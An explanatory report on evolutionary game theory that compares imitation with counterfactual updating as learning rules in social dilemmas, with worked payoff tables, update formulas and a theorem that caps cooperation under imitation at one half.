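# Imitation and counterfactual reasoning as learning rules for cooperation

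## Social dilemmas and the two questions a learner can ask

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which an agent's earnings depend on what other agents do. The agents may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. Classical game theory works out what fully rational agents would choose. Evolutionary game theory does not assume full rationality, and follows a population over time as agents act, earn something, and sometimes change their behaviour. An agent's *update rule* determines how it makes these changes, and this report covers two kinds. Under *imitation*, an agent compares its earnings with another agent's and tends to copy the one who earns more. Under *counterfactual updating*, it compares its earnings with what it would have earned from another action if the others had still acted as they did.

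Many authors call imitation "social learning", and counterfactual updating is also called "introspection dynamics" or "counterfactual thinking". *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) classifies imitation as an "extrinsic" rule, because the agent looks at what others earn, and counterfactual updating as an "intrinsic" rule, because the agent looks only at its own earnings and what they might have been. The difference matters because the two rules can lead the same agents, in the same game, to different amounts of cooperation.

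### Three games

A game has players, a list of actions for each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that stands for whatever is at stake, such as money, offspring or years out of prison.

Suppose two players, A and B, each choose whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. Giving is cooperation and refusing is defection. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

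| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A earns −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A therefore earns 1 more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. But if both defect, each earns 0, whereas each would earn 2 if both cooperated.

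A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. In a small game, we can find the equilibria by checking every cell. If both players cooperate, either would gain by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player would gain by defecting too. If both defect, a player who switched alone would drop from 0 to −1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium.

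Researchers studied learning in social dilemmas from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation wanted to know whether people would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium. In early 1950, they had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle on constant defection. In written comments on a draft of the results, John Nash pointed out that this did not make defection irrational in a game that people play only once.

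The story about prisoners came later, from the mathematician Albert Tucker. A prosecutor offers each of two suspects a lighter sentence for confessing, and "cooperating" means keeping silent, so the suspects cooperate with each other and not with the prosecutor. Cooperation is a technical term in this literature. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, use it for behaviour that benefits someone else, which in these games means another player. It may well harm outsiders. For example, firms that collude to keep prices high are cooperating in this sense, at their customers' expense.

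The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Players may pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by a *return factor*, r, and split equally among all members of the group, including free-riders. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* uses an example with four players and a return factor of 2. Each dollar a player contributes becomes two dollars, and that player gets 50 cents back. The table gives one player's net earnings.

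| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributes $1** | −$0.50 | $0.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| **Keeps the $1** | $0.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |

A player who neither pays in nor receives anything counts as earning zero. In every column, keeping the dollar pays 50 cents more than contributing it. In the only equilibrium, nobody contributes and everybody earns nothing, although everybody would earn a dollar if all contributed.

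In general, a contributor to a group of N players gets back r/N of each dollar contributed. When r is between 1 and N, the game is a *social dilemma*, meaning that each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. If r is below 1, the group loses money on every contribution. If r is above N, a contributor gets back more than a dollar for each dollar paid in, so a purely selfish player who understood the game would contribute.

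The stag hunt is a different sort of problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Pereira and Santos (2019), in *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*, give it these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, nobody is tempted to cheat a cooperating partner, because doing so means getting 3 instead of 4. The game is therefore not a social dilemma in the sense just defined. It has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. In either case, a hunter who switches alone does no better, and one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunters prefer the equilibrium where they hunt stag.

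The difficulty is coordination. Hunting stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will come, because at 75 per cent the expected payoff from the stag is 3, the same as the certain payoff from the hare. A hunter who thinks the odds are even expects 2 from the stag and does better with the hare. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium "risk-dominant".

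Some theorists think the stag hunt is a better general model of cooperation. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true prisoner's dilemma, so the problem of reaching it would have no solution. Pereira and Santos give this view some support by observing that many of the mechanisms known to help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma work by turning it into a coordination problem. But free-riders do gain in many real situations, and the first two games remain the right models for those. The stag hunt also has many-player versions, in which a group produces nothing until enough members contribute.

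### A population that learns

An equilibrium is a resting point. To explain how agents get there, and which of the two equilibria they reach in the stag hunt, we also have to specify a process.

Pereira and Santos use a population of Z = 50 agents who play in groups of N = 6. An agent's success is its average payoff over all the groups it could randomly be placed in, which is the same for all cooperators and the same for all defectors. One agent at a time then applies its update rule and either switches strategy or keeps its current one. The process repeats with the resulting mix of cooperators and defectors.

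Group size determines how many players share the return on a contribution. Population size determines how many others a learner can compare itself with, most of whom may never have played in its group. In the model of Foster and colleagues, the whole population plays a single game, so the two sizes are the same and an imitator can look only at players in its own group.

Most models add *mutation*, a small chance that the revising agent ignores payoffs and picks an action at random. Pereira and Santos set it at one in a hundred. Without mutation, pure imitators who all start out cooperating will cooperate forever, even in a prisoner's dilemma, because there is no defector to copy. If they all start out defecting, they will defect forever for the same reason. Mutation lets the population leave either state, and in the long run it makes the starting point irrelevant.

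One can then compute the share of time that the population spends with each number of cooperators, from 0 to 50. The average proportion of cooperators over this distribution is the *long-run cooperation rate*. If agents switched between the two actions without regard to payoffs, the rate would be one half, so a lower rate means that learning reduces cooperation on balance. The average does not show how much cooperation varies over time. A rate of 50 per cent might belong to a population that is always evenly split, or to one that swings between nearly full cooperation and nearly none.

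### What an agent has to know

When its turn to revise comes, an imitator asks in effect: *who is doing better than I am?* A counterfactual learner asks: *what would I have earned otherwise?*

The two questions can have different answers even when they concern the same round. In the public goods game above, with two contributors and two free-riders, each contributor nets nothing and each free-rider nets a dollar, so the gap between them is a dollar. But if one contributor had kept the money, the pot would have been smaller and that player would have earned 50 cents, half of what the comparison with the free-rider suggests. The discrepancy shrinks as the group grows. With the same return factor and a hundred players, the gap between contributors and free-riders is still a dollar, and the gain from withdrawing is 98 cents. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry can use a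 single graph, drawn for a very large population, to show both what cooperators and defectors earn and what one player would earn from either action.

In the public goods example, both comparisons favour defection and differ only in strength. In the stag hunt, they can favour different actions. Suppose two hunters compare themselves with each other after one went for the stag and got 0 and the other took a hare and got 3. If the stag hunter revises, it switches to the hare under either rule. If the hare hunter revises, it stays with the hare under imitation, because its partner earned less, but switches to the stag under counterfactual updating, because joining its partner would have earned it 4. Imitation can therefore take this pair only to the worse equilibrium, while counterfactual updating can take it to either, depending on who revises first. In the prisoner's dilemma, counterfactual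 updating cannot lead to cooperation, because the comparison always favours defection.

The rules also differ in what an agent must find out. An imitator has to observe another agent's action and payoff, but it need not know the return factor, the size of the group or even that it is playing a game. This makes imitation easy and, presumably, common. But the observed payoff can be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that a strategy may be earning well only because of the current mix of strategies around it, and that the advantage may disappear once many agents have copied it. An imitator also cannot adopt an action that nobody in the population is using.

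Another weakness of imitation is that the learner may copy an agent in a different position. Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe (2022), in *Introspection dynamics*, note that traditional models give all individuals the same strategies and payoff consequences, so in those models it makes sense to learn from whoever does best. But if one player is richer than another, or gives up more by contributing, what works for one may be a mistake for the other. A counterfactual learner compares its payoff only with what it would have received from another strategy, so its rule also applies in unequal games where no suitable role model exists, as *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) points out.

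A counterfactual learner can ignore what others earned, but it needs a model of its own payoffs to work out what it would have received from a different action, given what the others did. In the public goods game, that means knowing the return factor and the number of players who share the pot. Pereira and Santos call this a strong assumption that rules the method out in some settings, and they relax it by letting the agent guess with some error. Their agent also takes other players' behaviour as given and does not consider how they might react if it acted differently.

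### Where the two rules come from

Imitation entered the theory from biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used games to explain how animals fight, with payoffs that stood for reproductive success. The animals in such a model don't learn. Those with a successful strategy leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the strategy. In the Moran process, a standard model for populations of fixed size, one individual produces a copy of itself at each step, and the copy replaces another individual chosen at random. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce.

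The same mathematics also describes learning if a death is read as an agent giving up its old behaviour and a birth as that agent adopting another's. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a short proof of the link for very large populations. If each agent looks at a random other agent and copies it only when it earned more, with a probability proportional to the gap in earnings, the population follows the replicator equation on average. This is the central equation of evolutionary game theory, under which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average. The match is no longer exact if the probability is not proportional to the gap, as in the S-shaped rule that many models use.

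Foster and colleagues point out a drawback of this borrowing. Offspring cannot choose their parents, so the Moran process has no step at which an agent considers whether the new behaviour suits it. That is appropriate for genes, but when the process is used to model people or firms, agents will sometimes adopt a behaviour that lowers their own earnings.

Counterfactual updating has its roots in classical game theory, where a player's *best reply* is the action with the highest payoff given what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone is already playing a best reply. Pereira and Santos describe their rule as a simple form of "myopic" best response, meaning that the agent considers only the others' present behaviour. If its estimates are noisy enough, the agent will often choose the worse action. As the noise shrinks, it comes to switch when, and only when, the alternative has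 a higher payoff.

Counterfactual reasoning is probably the more rational of the two rules for a single decision, but this is less clear for a whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2011 result by Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm, who studied several rules, including one under which agents move only to actions with a higher expected payoff than their current one. Under this rule, in a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that is always slightly worse than paper, part of the population can keep playing the fourth action indefinitely. Proportional imitation, by contrast, eliminates such actions in symmetric two-player games, provided that every action has some users at the start.

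The other source is the psychology of regret. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021) summarises accounts in which regret is a response to the outcome that a different choice would have produced, and people who anticipate regret choose differently in the first place. A player who knows the payoff table can calculate that outcome exactly. Economists have since measured how strongly players respond to regret. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) showed laboratory players what their other actions would have earned, and estimated the strength of the response from their later choices.

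## The two rules written out and applied to one game

The example is again the public goods game with four players, two of whom contribute 1 and two of whom contribute nothing. The four make up the whole population. With a return factor of 2, as before, a cooperator nets 0 and a defector 1. With a return factor of 6, the two contributions become 12 and each player's share is 3, so a cooperator nets 2 and a defector 3.

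The second game is no longer a social dilemma, because the return factor exceeds the number of players and so cooperating gives a player a higher payoff than defecting. Ideally, players would learn to cooperate more in the second game than in the first, but whether they do depends on the update rule.

### Imitation

The most widely used version of imitation is the *Fermi rule*:

1. Pick one player at random to revise its action, and another at random as its role model.
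2. Subtract the reviser's payoff from the role model's payoff, and call the difference d.
3. Let the reviser copy the role model's action with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

Here β is the selection intensity. At β = 0, the reviser copies with probability one half whatever the payoffs. As β grows, p approaches 1 when the role model earns more and 0 when it earns less. The formula comes from physics, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) treats β as an inverse temperature. Players copy almost at random when the temperature is high and act on the smallest advantage when it is low. The value of β depends on the units of payoff, so if we restated dollars as cents, we would have to divide β by 100 to keep the same behaviour. The example uses β = 1.

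A defector who meets a cooperator faces d = −1 and copies with probability 0.27. A cooperator who meets a defector faces d = 1 and copies with probability 0.73. Both probabilities are the same for either return factor because all four players receive the same share of the pot. Subtracting one payoff from another cancels that share and leaves only the cooperator's own contribution. As Foster and colleagues point out, the return factor therefore has no effect on learning under this rule.

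In the *Moran process*, read as a model of learning, the reviser always takes over its role model's action, and a player's chance of serving as the role model is proportional to its fitness. The usual definition of fitness is

f = 1 − w + w × payoff,

where w is a selection intensity between 0 and 1. If j of N players cooperate, the chance that the role model is a cooperator is

j × f(C) / [j × f(C) + (N − j) × f(D)],

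where f(C) and f(D) are the fitness of a cooperator and of a defector. With w = 0.5 and a return factor of 2, these are 0.5 and 1, and the chance is one third. With a return factor of 6, they are 1.5 and 2, and it rises to three sevenths. The return factor matters here because the process works with ratios of fitness, and a gap of 1 counts for less when everyone earns more. Still, a cooperator remains the less likely role model, and Foster and colleagues prove that neither form of imitation can lift long-run cooperation above one half in such a game. The Moran process also needs more information than the Fermi rule, since the choice of role model depends on everyone's payoff.

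In a very large population, chance evens out and an equation can describe the path. Let x be the share of cooperators. The *replicator equation* for two actions is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff).

The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often cooperators and defectors meet, and is zero when everyone does the same thing. Suppose a very large population plays in a single public goods game, so defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators. The ratio of cooperators to defectors then shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, per unit of time. If half the population cooperates at the start, 27 per cent cooperate after one unit and 12 per cent after two.

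The Fermi rule leads to a similar equation. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco show that the payoff difference enters through an S-shaped function, the hyperbolic tangent of β/2 times the difference. When β is small, the function is almost a straight line, so the result is the replicator equation with only its speed changed. When β is large, the function depends only on which action earns more. A finite population adds a random term, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the population size.

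Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert show in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (2005) that the Moran process has yet another limit, an "adjusted" replicator equation that divides the payoff difference by the population's average fitness. In a prisoner's dilemma, this changes only how fast cooperation declines. But in a game like matching pennies, where one side wants to match the other's choice and the other side wants to avoid a match, the standard equation produces endless cycles, while the adjusted one leads to the mixed equilibrium. The two equations coincide when payoffs hardly affect fitness, because average fitness then barely varies. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) derives the standard equation for this case, known as weak selection.

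### Counterfactual updating

The version of counterfactual updating that Couto and colleagues call *introspection dynamics* also has three steps:

1. Pick one player at random to revise its action.
2. Let it pick another of its own actions at random and work out what it would have earned from that action, if the others had acted as they did. Subtract what it actually earned, and call the difference g.
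3. Let it switch with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βg)).

The formula is the same as in the Fermi rule, and only the payoff difference used in it changes. If one of the two defectors had contributed, there would have been three contributions. With a return factor of 2, each share would have been 1.5, and that player would have netted 0.5 instead of 1. With a return factor of 6, each share would have been 4.5, and the player would have netted 3.5 instead of 3.

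| For a defector, with β = 1 | Return factor 2 | Return factor 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1 | 3 |
| A cooperator's payoff | 0 | 2 |
| Own payoff if it had contributed | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Chance of copying a cooperator it meets | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Chance of switching after a counterfactual comparison | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Only two of the other three players are cooperators, so the imitator's overall chance of switching is two thirds of the table's 0.27, or 0.18.

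As β grows, counterfactual updating approaches *best reply*. At β = 10, the defector's chance of switching is below 1 per cent with a return factor of 2 and above 99 per cent with a return factor of 6. If there are more than two actions, even a noise-free player may take several steps to find the best one, because it considers one random alternative at a time and switches to any with a higher payoff. Couto and colleagues see this as an advantage, since best-reply models require a player to know the entire payoff table.

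Even very slight noise can determine which equilibrium players spend most of their time in. Without noise, two hunters in the stag hunt who always play a best reply stay in whichever equilibrium they reach first. With slight noise, they occasionally leave it. Couto and colleagues show that as the noise shrinks, the hunters spend nearly all their time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in the previous section's stag hunt is the one where both hunt hare. Even at β = 1, the formula from Couto and colleagues implies that both players hunt hare about seven times as often as both hunt stag.

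### Aspiration rules

In a third kind of rule, a player compares its payoff with a target, A. It switches with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (payoff − A))),

so it is likely to switch when it falls short of the target and likely to stay when it exceeds it. The player need not know anyone else's payoff or how the game works. But the target says nothing about which action would be better. With a target of 1 and a return factor of 2, a cooperator in the example switches with probability 0.73 and a defector with probability 0.5. With a return factor of 6, everyone is above the target, and the probabilities fall to 0.27 and 0.12.

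The results depend heavily on the target. Foster and colleagues find that when it is very high, all players are dissatisfied and keep switching, so cooperation ends up near one half. When it is low, defectors may be satisfied and keep defecting, even if cooperating would give them a higher payoff.

### How actions disappear and return

Without mutation, the four imitators eventually all choose the same action, and then nothing can change. If they start as two cooperators and two defectors, a formula by Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco gives a probability of 0.12 that they end in full cooperation and 0.88 that they end in full defection, whatever the return factor. A finite population of imitators eventually loses one of the two actions even in games where the replicator equation predicts that both will coexist forever. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) adds that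 the waiting time in such games grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population the loss may never happen in practice.

Traulsen and Hauert call imitation "non-innovative" because an extinct action cannot reappear. Best reply is "innovative": players can choose an action that nobody currently uses. Counterfactual updating in general also allows this. If all four players defect, a player who revises switches to cooperation with probability 0.38 when the return factor is 2 and 0.62 when it is 6. Without noise, the player would switch only when the return factor is 6, so noise-free learners recover a lost action only if it raises their payoff.

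Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, observed this difference in simulations. Each simulated player had its own tendencies to cooperate and revised them during the game. Under imitation, usually only one set of tendencies survived in each run, and it mostly differed from run to run. Under either best reply or an aspiration-based rule, nearly as many sets survived as there were players.

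Mutation can bring a lost action back to a population of imitators, but it does not help the action spread. Suppose the return factor is 6, all four players defect, and one of them switches to cooperation by mutation. Its payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, but the other three now earn 1.5 each, so if it compares itself with any of them, it will probably go back to defecting. The chance that cooperation spreads to the whole group is 3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if players copied without regard to payoffs. If a single player defects among three cooperators, the chance that defection spreads to the whole group is 64 per cent. When mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, all four players therefore defect about 95 per cent of the time.

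The next table gives the four players' long-run cooperation rates under all four rules, calculated with the same reasoning. Mutations are rare for the two forms of imitation and absent for the other two rules.

| Update rule | Return factor 2 | Return factor 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, Fermi rule (β = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Imitation, Moran process (w = 0.5) | 9% | 27% |
| Aspiration rule (β = 1, target 1) | 45% | 60% |
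| Counterfactual updating (β = 1) | 38% | 62% |

Players using counterfactual updating reach 38 per cent cooperation only by making mistakes, so the rule does not solve the social dilemma. Defecting earns more when the return factor is 2, but players often contribute anyway because the loss from contributing, 0.5, is small relative to the noise. At β = 10 their cooperation rate falls below 1 per cent. With a return factor of 6, a higher β has the opposite effect and brings them close to full cooperation.

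The two rules do not always differ this much. Couto and colleagues compared counterfactual updating with the Fermi rule across all symmetric two-player, two-action games. The imitators belonged to a population of 50 and earned their average payoff against all the others, so a player and its role model did not share a pot that linked their payoffs. The two rules produced very similar cooperation rates except in "snowdrift" games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. There, imitation led to a mixed population whose share of cooperators varied with the payoffs. Counterfactual learners tended to settle into pairs with one cooperator and one defector, which gives a cooperation rate of about one half regardless of the payoffs.

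### A formula for long-run cooperation

Finding the long-run behaviour of N counterfactual learners generally requires tracking all 2^N combinations of their actions, which is more than a million for 20 players. The public goods game allows a shortcut because it is *additive*, meaning that what a player gains by switching actions does not depend on what the others do. In the example, when the return factor is 2, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 whether nobody else contributes or everybody else does.

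It follows that a player's current action has no influence on its next one. With a return factor of 2, a defector who revises switches to cooperation with probability 0.38. A cooperator who revises switches to defection with probability 0.62, so it stays with cooperation with probability 0.38 as well. Each revision is like tossing a biased coin, and in the long run the group behaves like four independent coins. All four players defect 15 per cent of the time and all four cooperate 2 per cent of the time. For a player who contributes c in a group of N, the long-run probability of cooperating is

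p = 1 / (1 + e^(βc(1 − r/N))).

This is above one half exactly when r is greater than N. Increasing the contribution has the same effect as increasing β. It makes players more responsive to their incentives, which raises cooperation when r exceeds N and lowers it otherwise. Group size alone can reverse the result. With a return factor of 7, a player mostly cooperates in a group of 5 but mostly defects in a group of 200.

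*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* extends this result, which originally covered only learning without mutation. If a revising player mutates to cooperation with probability m and to defection with probability n, its long-run probability of cooperating becomes

(1 − m − n) × p + m.

With m = n = 0.1, the 38 and 62 per cent in the example become 40 and 60 per cent. Equal mutation rates pull cooperation towards one half but never past it. But if players mutate to cooperation much more often than to defection, they may cooperate most of the time even though defecting gives a higher payoff. The extended formula also holds for pure best reply. A player who would lose by cooperating then cooperates only when it has mutated, with probability m.

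The extension also lets each player have its own contribution, return factor and selection intensity. In one example, three players contribute 1, 2 and 3, with return factors of 1, 3 and 9. At β = 2, and with both mutation rates at 0.1, they cooperate 27, 50 and 90 per cent of the time. Each player's cooperation rate depends only on its own parameters and the group size.

The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section is additive because giving always lowers the player's own payoff by 1, but many games are not additive. In another prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting then gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the formula does not apply. It also does not apply to the stag hunt, where the better action depends on what the other player does.

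### Players with different costs and abilities

Copying may be impossible when players differ. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* studies opponents with different memory capacities. A player who cannot remember the last round cannot copy a strategy that depends on it, and the study uses introspection dynamics instead of imitation.

Even when copying is possible, it can be harmful. Suppose that in the three-player example only the third player contributes. Its 3 units become 27, and each player's share is 9, so the contributor nets 6 and the other two net 9. Under the Fermi rule with β = 2, a contributor that compares itself with one of the others will almost certainly copy that player and stop contributing, and then all three earn nothing. Under counterfactual updating, it would almost certainly continue, since stopping would reduce its payoff from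 6 to 0.

In some games, the players do best by taking different roles. Couto and colleagues analyse the volunteer's dilemma, in which both players receive a benefit if at least one of them volunteers. If the benefit is 1 and volunteering costs one player 0.6 and the other 0.1, the low-cost player nets 0.9 by volunteering alone, while its partner gets 1. An imitator would be inclined to copy the partner and stop volunteering, which would leave both with nothing. For counterfactual learners with β = 5, the formula implies that the low-cost player volunteers alone about 87 per cent of the time.

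Unequal costs can raise cooperation among counterfactual learners. In a prisoner's dilemma, again at β = 5, Couto and colleagues find that a player with a cost of 0.6 cooperates about 5 per cent of the time and a partner with a cost of 0.1 about 38 per cent, an average of 21 per cent. If both players had the average cost of 0.35, each would cooperate 15 per cent of the time.

Modellers can adapt imitation to unequal players by dividing them into types and letting each player copy only others of its own type. Couto and colleagues note that this common approach is hard to apply when the types have no clear boundaries, or when every player is unique and so has nobody to copy.

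## Why it matters whom an imitator is compared with

An imitator adopts an action because someone who uses it earns more. An agent can get ahead of others by raising its own payoff or by lowering theirs. Economists call behaviour *spiteful* if it lowers an agent's own payoff but lowers its rivals' payoffs even more. Behaviour can be spiteful in this sense without the agent intending any harm or its imitators noticing any.

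In a public goods game with four players and a return factor of 6, for example, each contribution of 1 adds 1.5 to every player's share. A cooperator who stops contributing saves 1 and loses 1.5, which leaves it 0.5 poorer. The other three players also lose 1.5 each but save nothing, so the player who withdrew gains 1 on each of them. With a return factor of 2, withdrawing makes the player 0.5 richer and each of the others 0.5 poorer, so it again gains 1 on each of them. Whatever the return factor, a player who withdraws gains on each of the others exactly the amount it no longer contributes.

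Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used the same idea against Milton Friedman's well-known argument that economists may treat firms as profit maximisers because competition drives out firms that behave differently. Schaffer showed that the argument can fail when firms have market power, meaning that each is large enough to affect the others' profits. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it harms its competitors more than itself, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

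### A ceiling on cooperation

Foster and colleagues prove that this effect limits cooperation. Their theorem covers two-action games in which every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both actions are in use. The players may differ in what they contribute and receive. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, the long-run cooperation rate under imitation cannot exceed one half.

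The theorem applies to a class of imitation rules that includes the Fermi rule and the Moran process. Under these rules, the chance that a player switches actions depends only on current payoffs. It rises with the payoffs of players who already use the new action and never rises with the payoffs of the others. The rules must also have no built-in preference for either action.

The proof compares the real process with a "neutral" one, in which the players follow the same rule but all earn the same. It has three steps:

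1. The real process never favours cooperation more than the neutral one does. Take any state with both cooperators and defectors, and give everyone the payoff of the lowest-earning defector. All cooperators now earn more than before, and no defector does. Switches to cooperation become more likely, and switches to defection become less likely.
2. In the neutral process, the long-run cooperation rate is exactly one half. Since payoffs are equal, swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" changes nothing, so neither action can be more common than the other.
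3. In the neutral process, extra cooperators at the start never lead to fewer cooperators later. To see this, run the process twice with the same random draws, and let some players cooperate in the second run who defect in the first. From then on, everyone who cooperates in the first run also cooperates in the second.

The third step is needed to rule out the possibility that a disadvantage at each step of the process turns into an advantage later. The real process therefore has a long-run rate no higher than that of the neutral process, which is one half.

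The theorem applies whether or not a player would gain by cooperating. When the whole population plays a single public goods game, defectors earn more than cooperators at any return factor r, so the ceiling holds even if r exceeds N and full cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not cover the stag hunt, because stag hunters earn more than the other players once enough of them hunt stag.

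Foster and colleagues also calculated long-run cooperation rates for populations of 2 to 8 players with unequal contributions. For each population size they combined ten return factors with ten levels of total contributions, ten selection intensities and four mutation rates. The lowest return factor was always 0.5, and the highest was 1.5 times the number of players. This gave 28,000 parameter sets for each rule except the aspiration rule, which had 280,000 because it also needs a target. The table gives the percentage of sets in which the cooperation rate exceeded one half.

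| Update rule | All sets | r below N | r above N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, Fermi rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation, Moran process | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterfactual updating | 36% | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration rule | 36% | 0% | 90% |

For counterfactual updating, the missing tenth in the last column consists of the sets with zero selection intensity, where the cooperation rate is exactly one half.

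In the column for r below N, the game is either a true social dilemma or one where contributions lose money for the whole group, and cooperation never exceeds one half under either rule. The "intrinsic escape" in the paper's title is counterfactual learners' escape from a limit that imitation creates, not from the dilemma. They cooperate more than Fermi imitators at the same selection intensity, but only by mistake, as in the earlier example with 38 and 5 per cent.

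The sweep is more a check than independent evidence, because the theorem already guarantees the zeros for imitation and the formula for additive games guarantees that counterfactual learners cross one half at r = N. The 36 per cent reflects the share of chosen return factors above N. In simulations of larger groups, with 10 to 100 players and a return factor of 1.3 times the group size, imitators stayed well below one half and counterfactual learners stayed clearly above it. The aspiration rule was just above one half, by a margin that shrank as the group grew.

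### Role models from other groups

In these calculations, an imitator and its role model always share the same pot. Suppose instead that groups of N are drawn at random from a population of Z agents, and that an agent may copy any of the other Z − 1. Consider a cooperator and a defector who compare their earnings.

The cooperator and the defector played in the same group with probability (N − 1)/(Z − 1). In that case, both received the same share, and the cooperator earned c less because it contributed c.

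When a cooperator and a defector played in different groups, each had, on average, the same number of cooperators among its fellow players. But the cooperator's pot also contained its own contribution, which returned rc/N to it. The cooperator therefore earned c(r/N − 1) more than the defector on average, a difference that is negative when r is below N. A counterfactual learner would calculate the same gain for switching from defection to cooperation.

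Averaging over the two cases gives the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors:

c × [(r/N) × (1 − (N − 1)/(Z − 1)) − 1].

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) derives an equivalent formula by summing over all the groups an agent might join. The gap doesn't depend on how many agents currently cooperate. If the group is the whole population (Z = N), the gap is −c for any return factor. If Z is much larger than N, the gap approaches c(r/N − 1), and imitators and counterfactual learners respond to the same number.

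The next table gives the gap for groups of four and contributions of 1.

| Population size | Return factor 2 | Return factor 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −0.67 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −0.52 | 0.45 |
| Very large | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual gain, any population | −0.50 | 0.50 |

With a return factor of 6 and β = 1, a defector who meets a cooperator copies it with probability 0.27 in a population of 4, 0.5 in a population of 10 and 0.61 in a population of 100. A counterfactual learner would switch with probability 0.62 in all three. The populations differ only in the pool of possible role models, since the groups, the pot and the formula for switching are the same.

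The gap is positive, so that imitation favours cooperation, only if

r > N(Z − 1)/(Z − N).

Counterfactual updating favours cooperation if r > N. The two rules therefore favour opposite behaviours when the return factor lies between these thresholds. For groups of four, this range runs from 4 to 6 in a population of 10, but only from 4 to about 4.1 in a population of 100. In the population of 50 with groups of six that Pereira and Santos used, it runs from 6 to about 6.7. In a linear public goods game, the difference between the rules will thus be small in studies that draw small groups from a large population and large in studies where everyone plays together.

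A larger population removes the reward for spite but leaves the dilemma in place. With a return factor of 2, the gap stays negative in every row of the table, and the two rules converge on defection as the population grows.

The formula also assumes that agents compare average earnings. In a single round, an agent's earnings depend heavily on which group it happens to join. With a return factor of 6, a defector grouped with three cooperators earns 4.5, while a cooperator grouped with three defectors earns 0.5. An imitator who saw only those two results would conclude that defection earns far more, although cooperation earns more on average across groups. A counterfactual learner avoids this error because it holds its own group fixed.

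The formula also does not apply when groups are not random, as on a network. However, studies have found a similar tendency on grids. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011), for example, found that the return factor needed for cooperation falls as the set of players an agent can copy differs more from the set it plays with.

### Copying a competitor

Economists have studied the same problem in markets. In a *Cournot* market, several firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firms cooperate with each other by limiting output to keep the price high.

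Suppose two firms face a price of 120 minus their total output and have no production costs. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 30, which gives a price of 60 and a profit of 1,800 each. But either firm could then earn more by raising its output. When each produces 40, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600. Neither can gain by changing its output alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium.

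Suppose one firm raises its output from 40 to 50. The price drops to 30, so the firm earns 1,500 and its rival, still producing 40, earns 1,200. If the first firm were a counterfactual learner, it would compare 1,500 with the 1,600 it would have earned at 40, and return to 40. If the rival is an imitator, it sees that the first firm earned 300 more than it did, and raises its own output to 50. Both firms then earn only 1,000 each. A counterfactual learner in the rival's position would have stayed at 40, because producing 50 would have earned it 1,000 instead of 1,200.

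The table shows what happens when one of two equal firms raises its output by 10.

| Output of each firm at the start | Profit of each firm | Profit of the firm that expands | Profit of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
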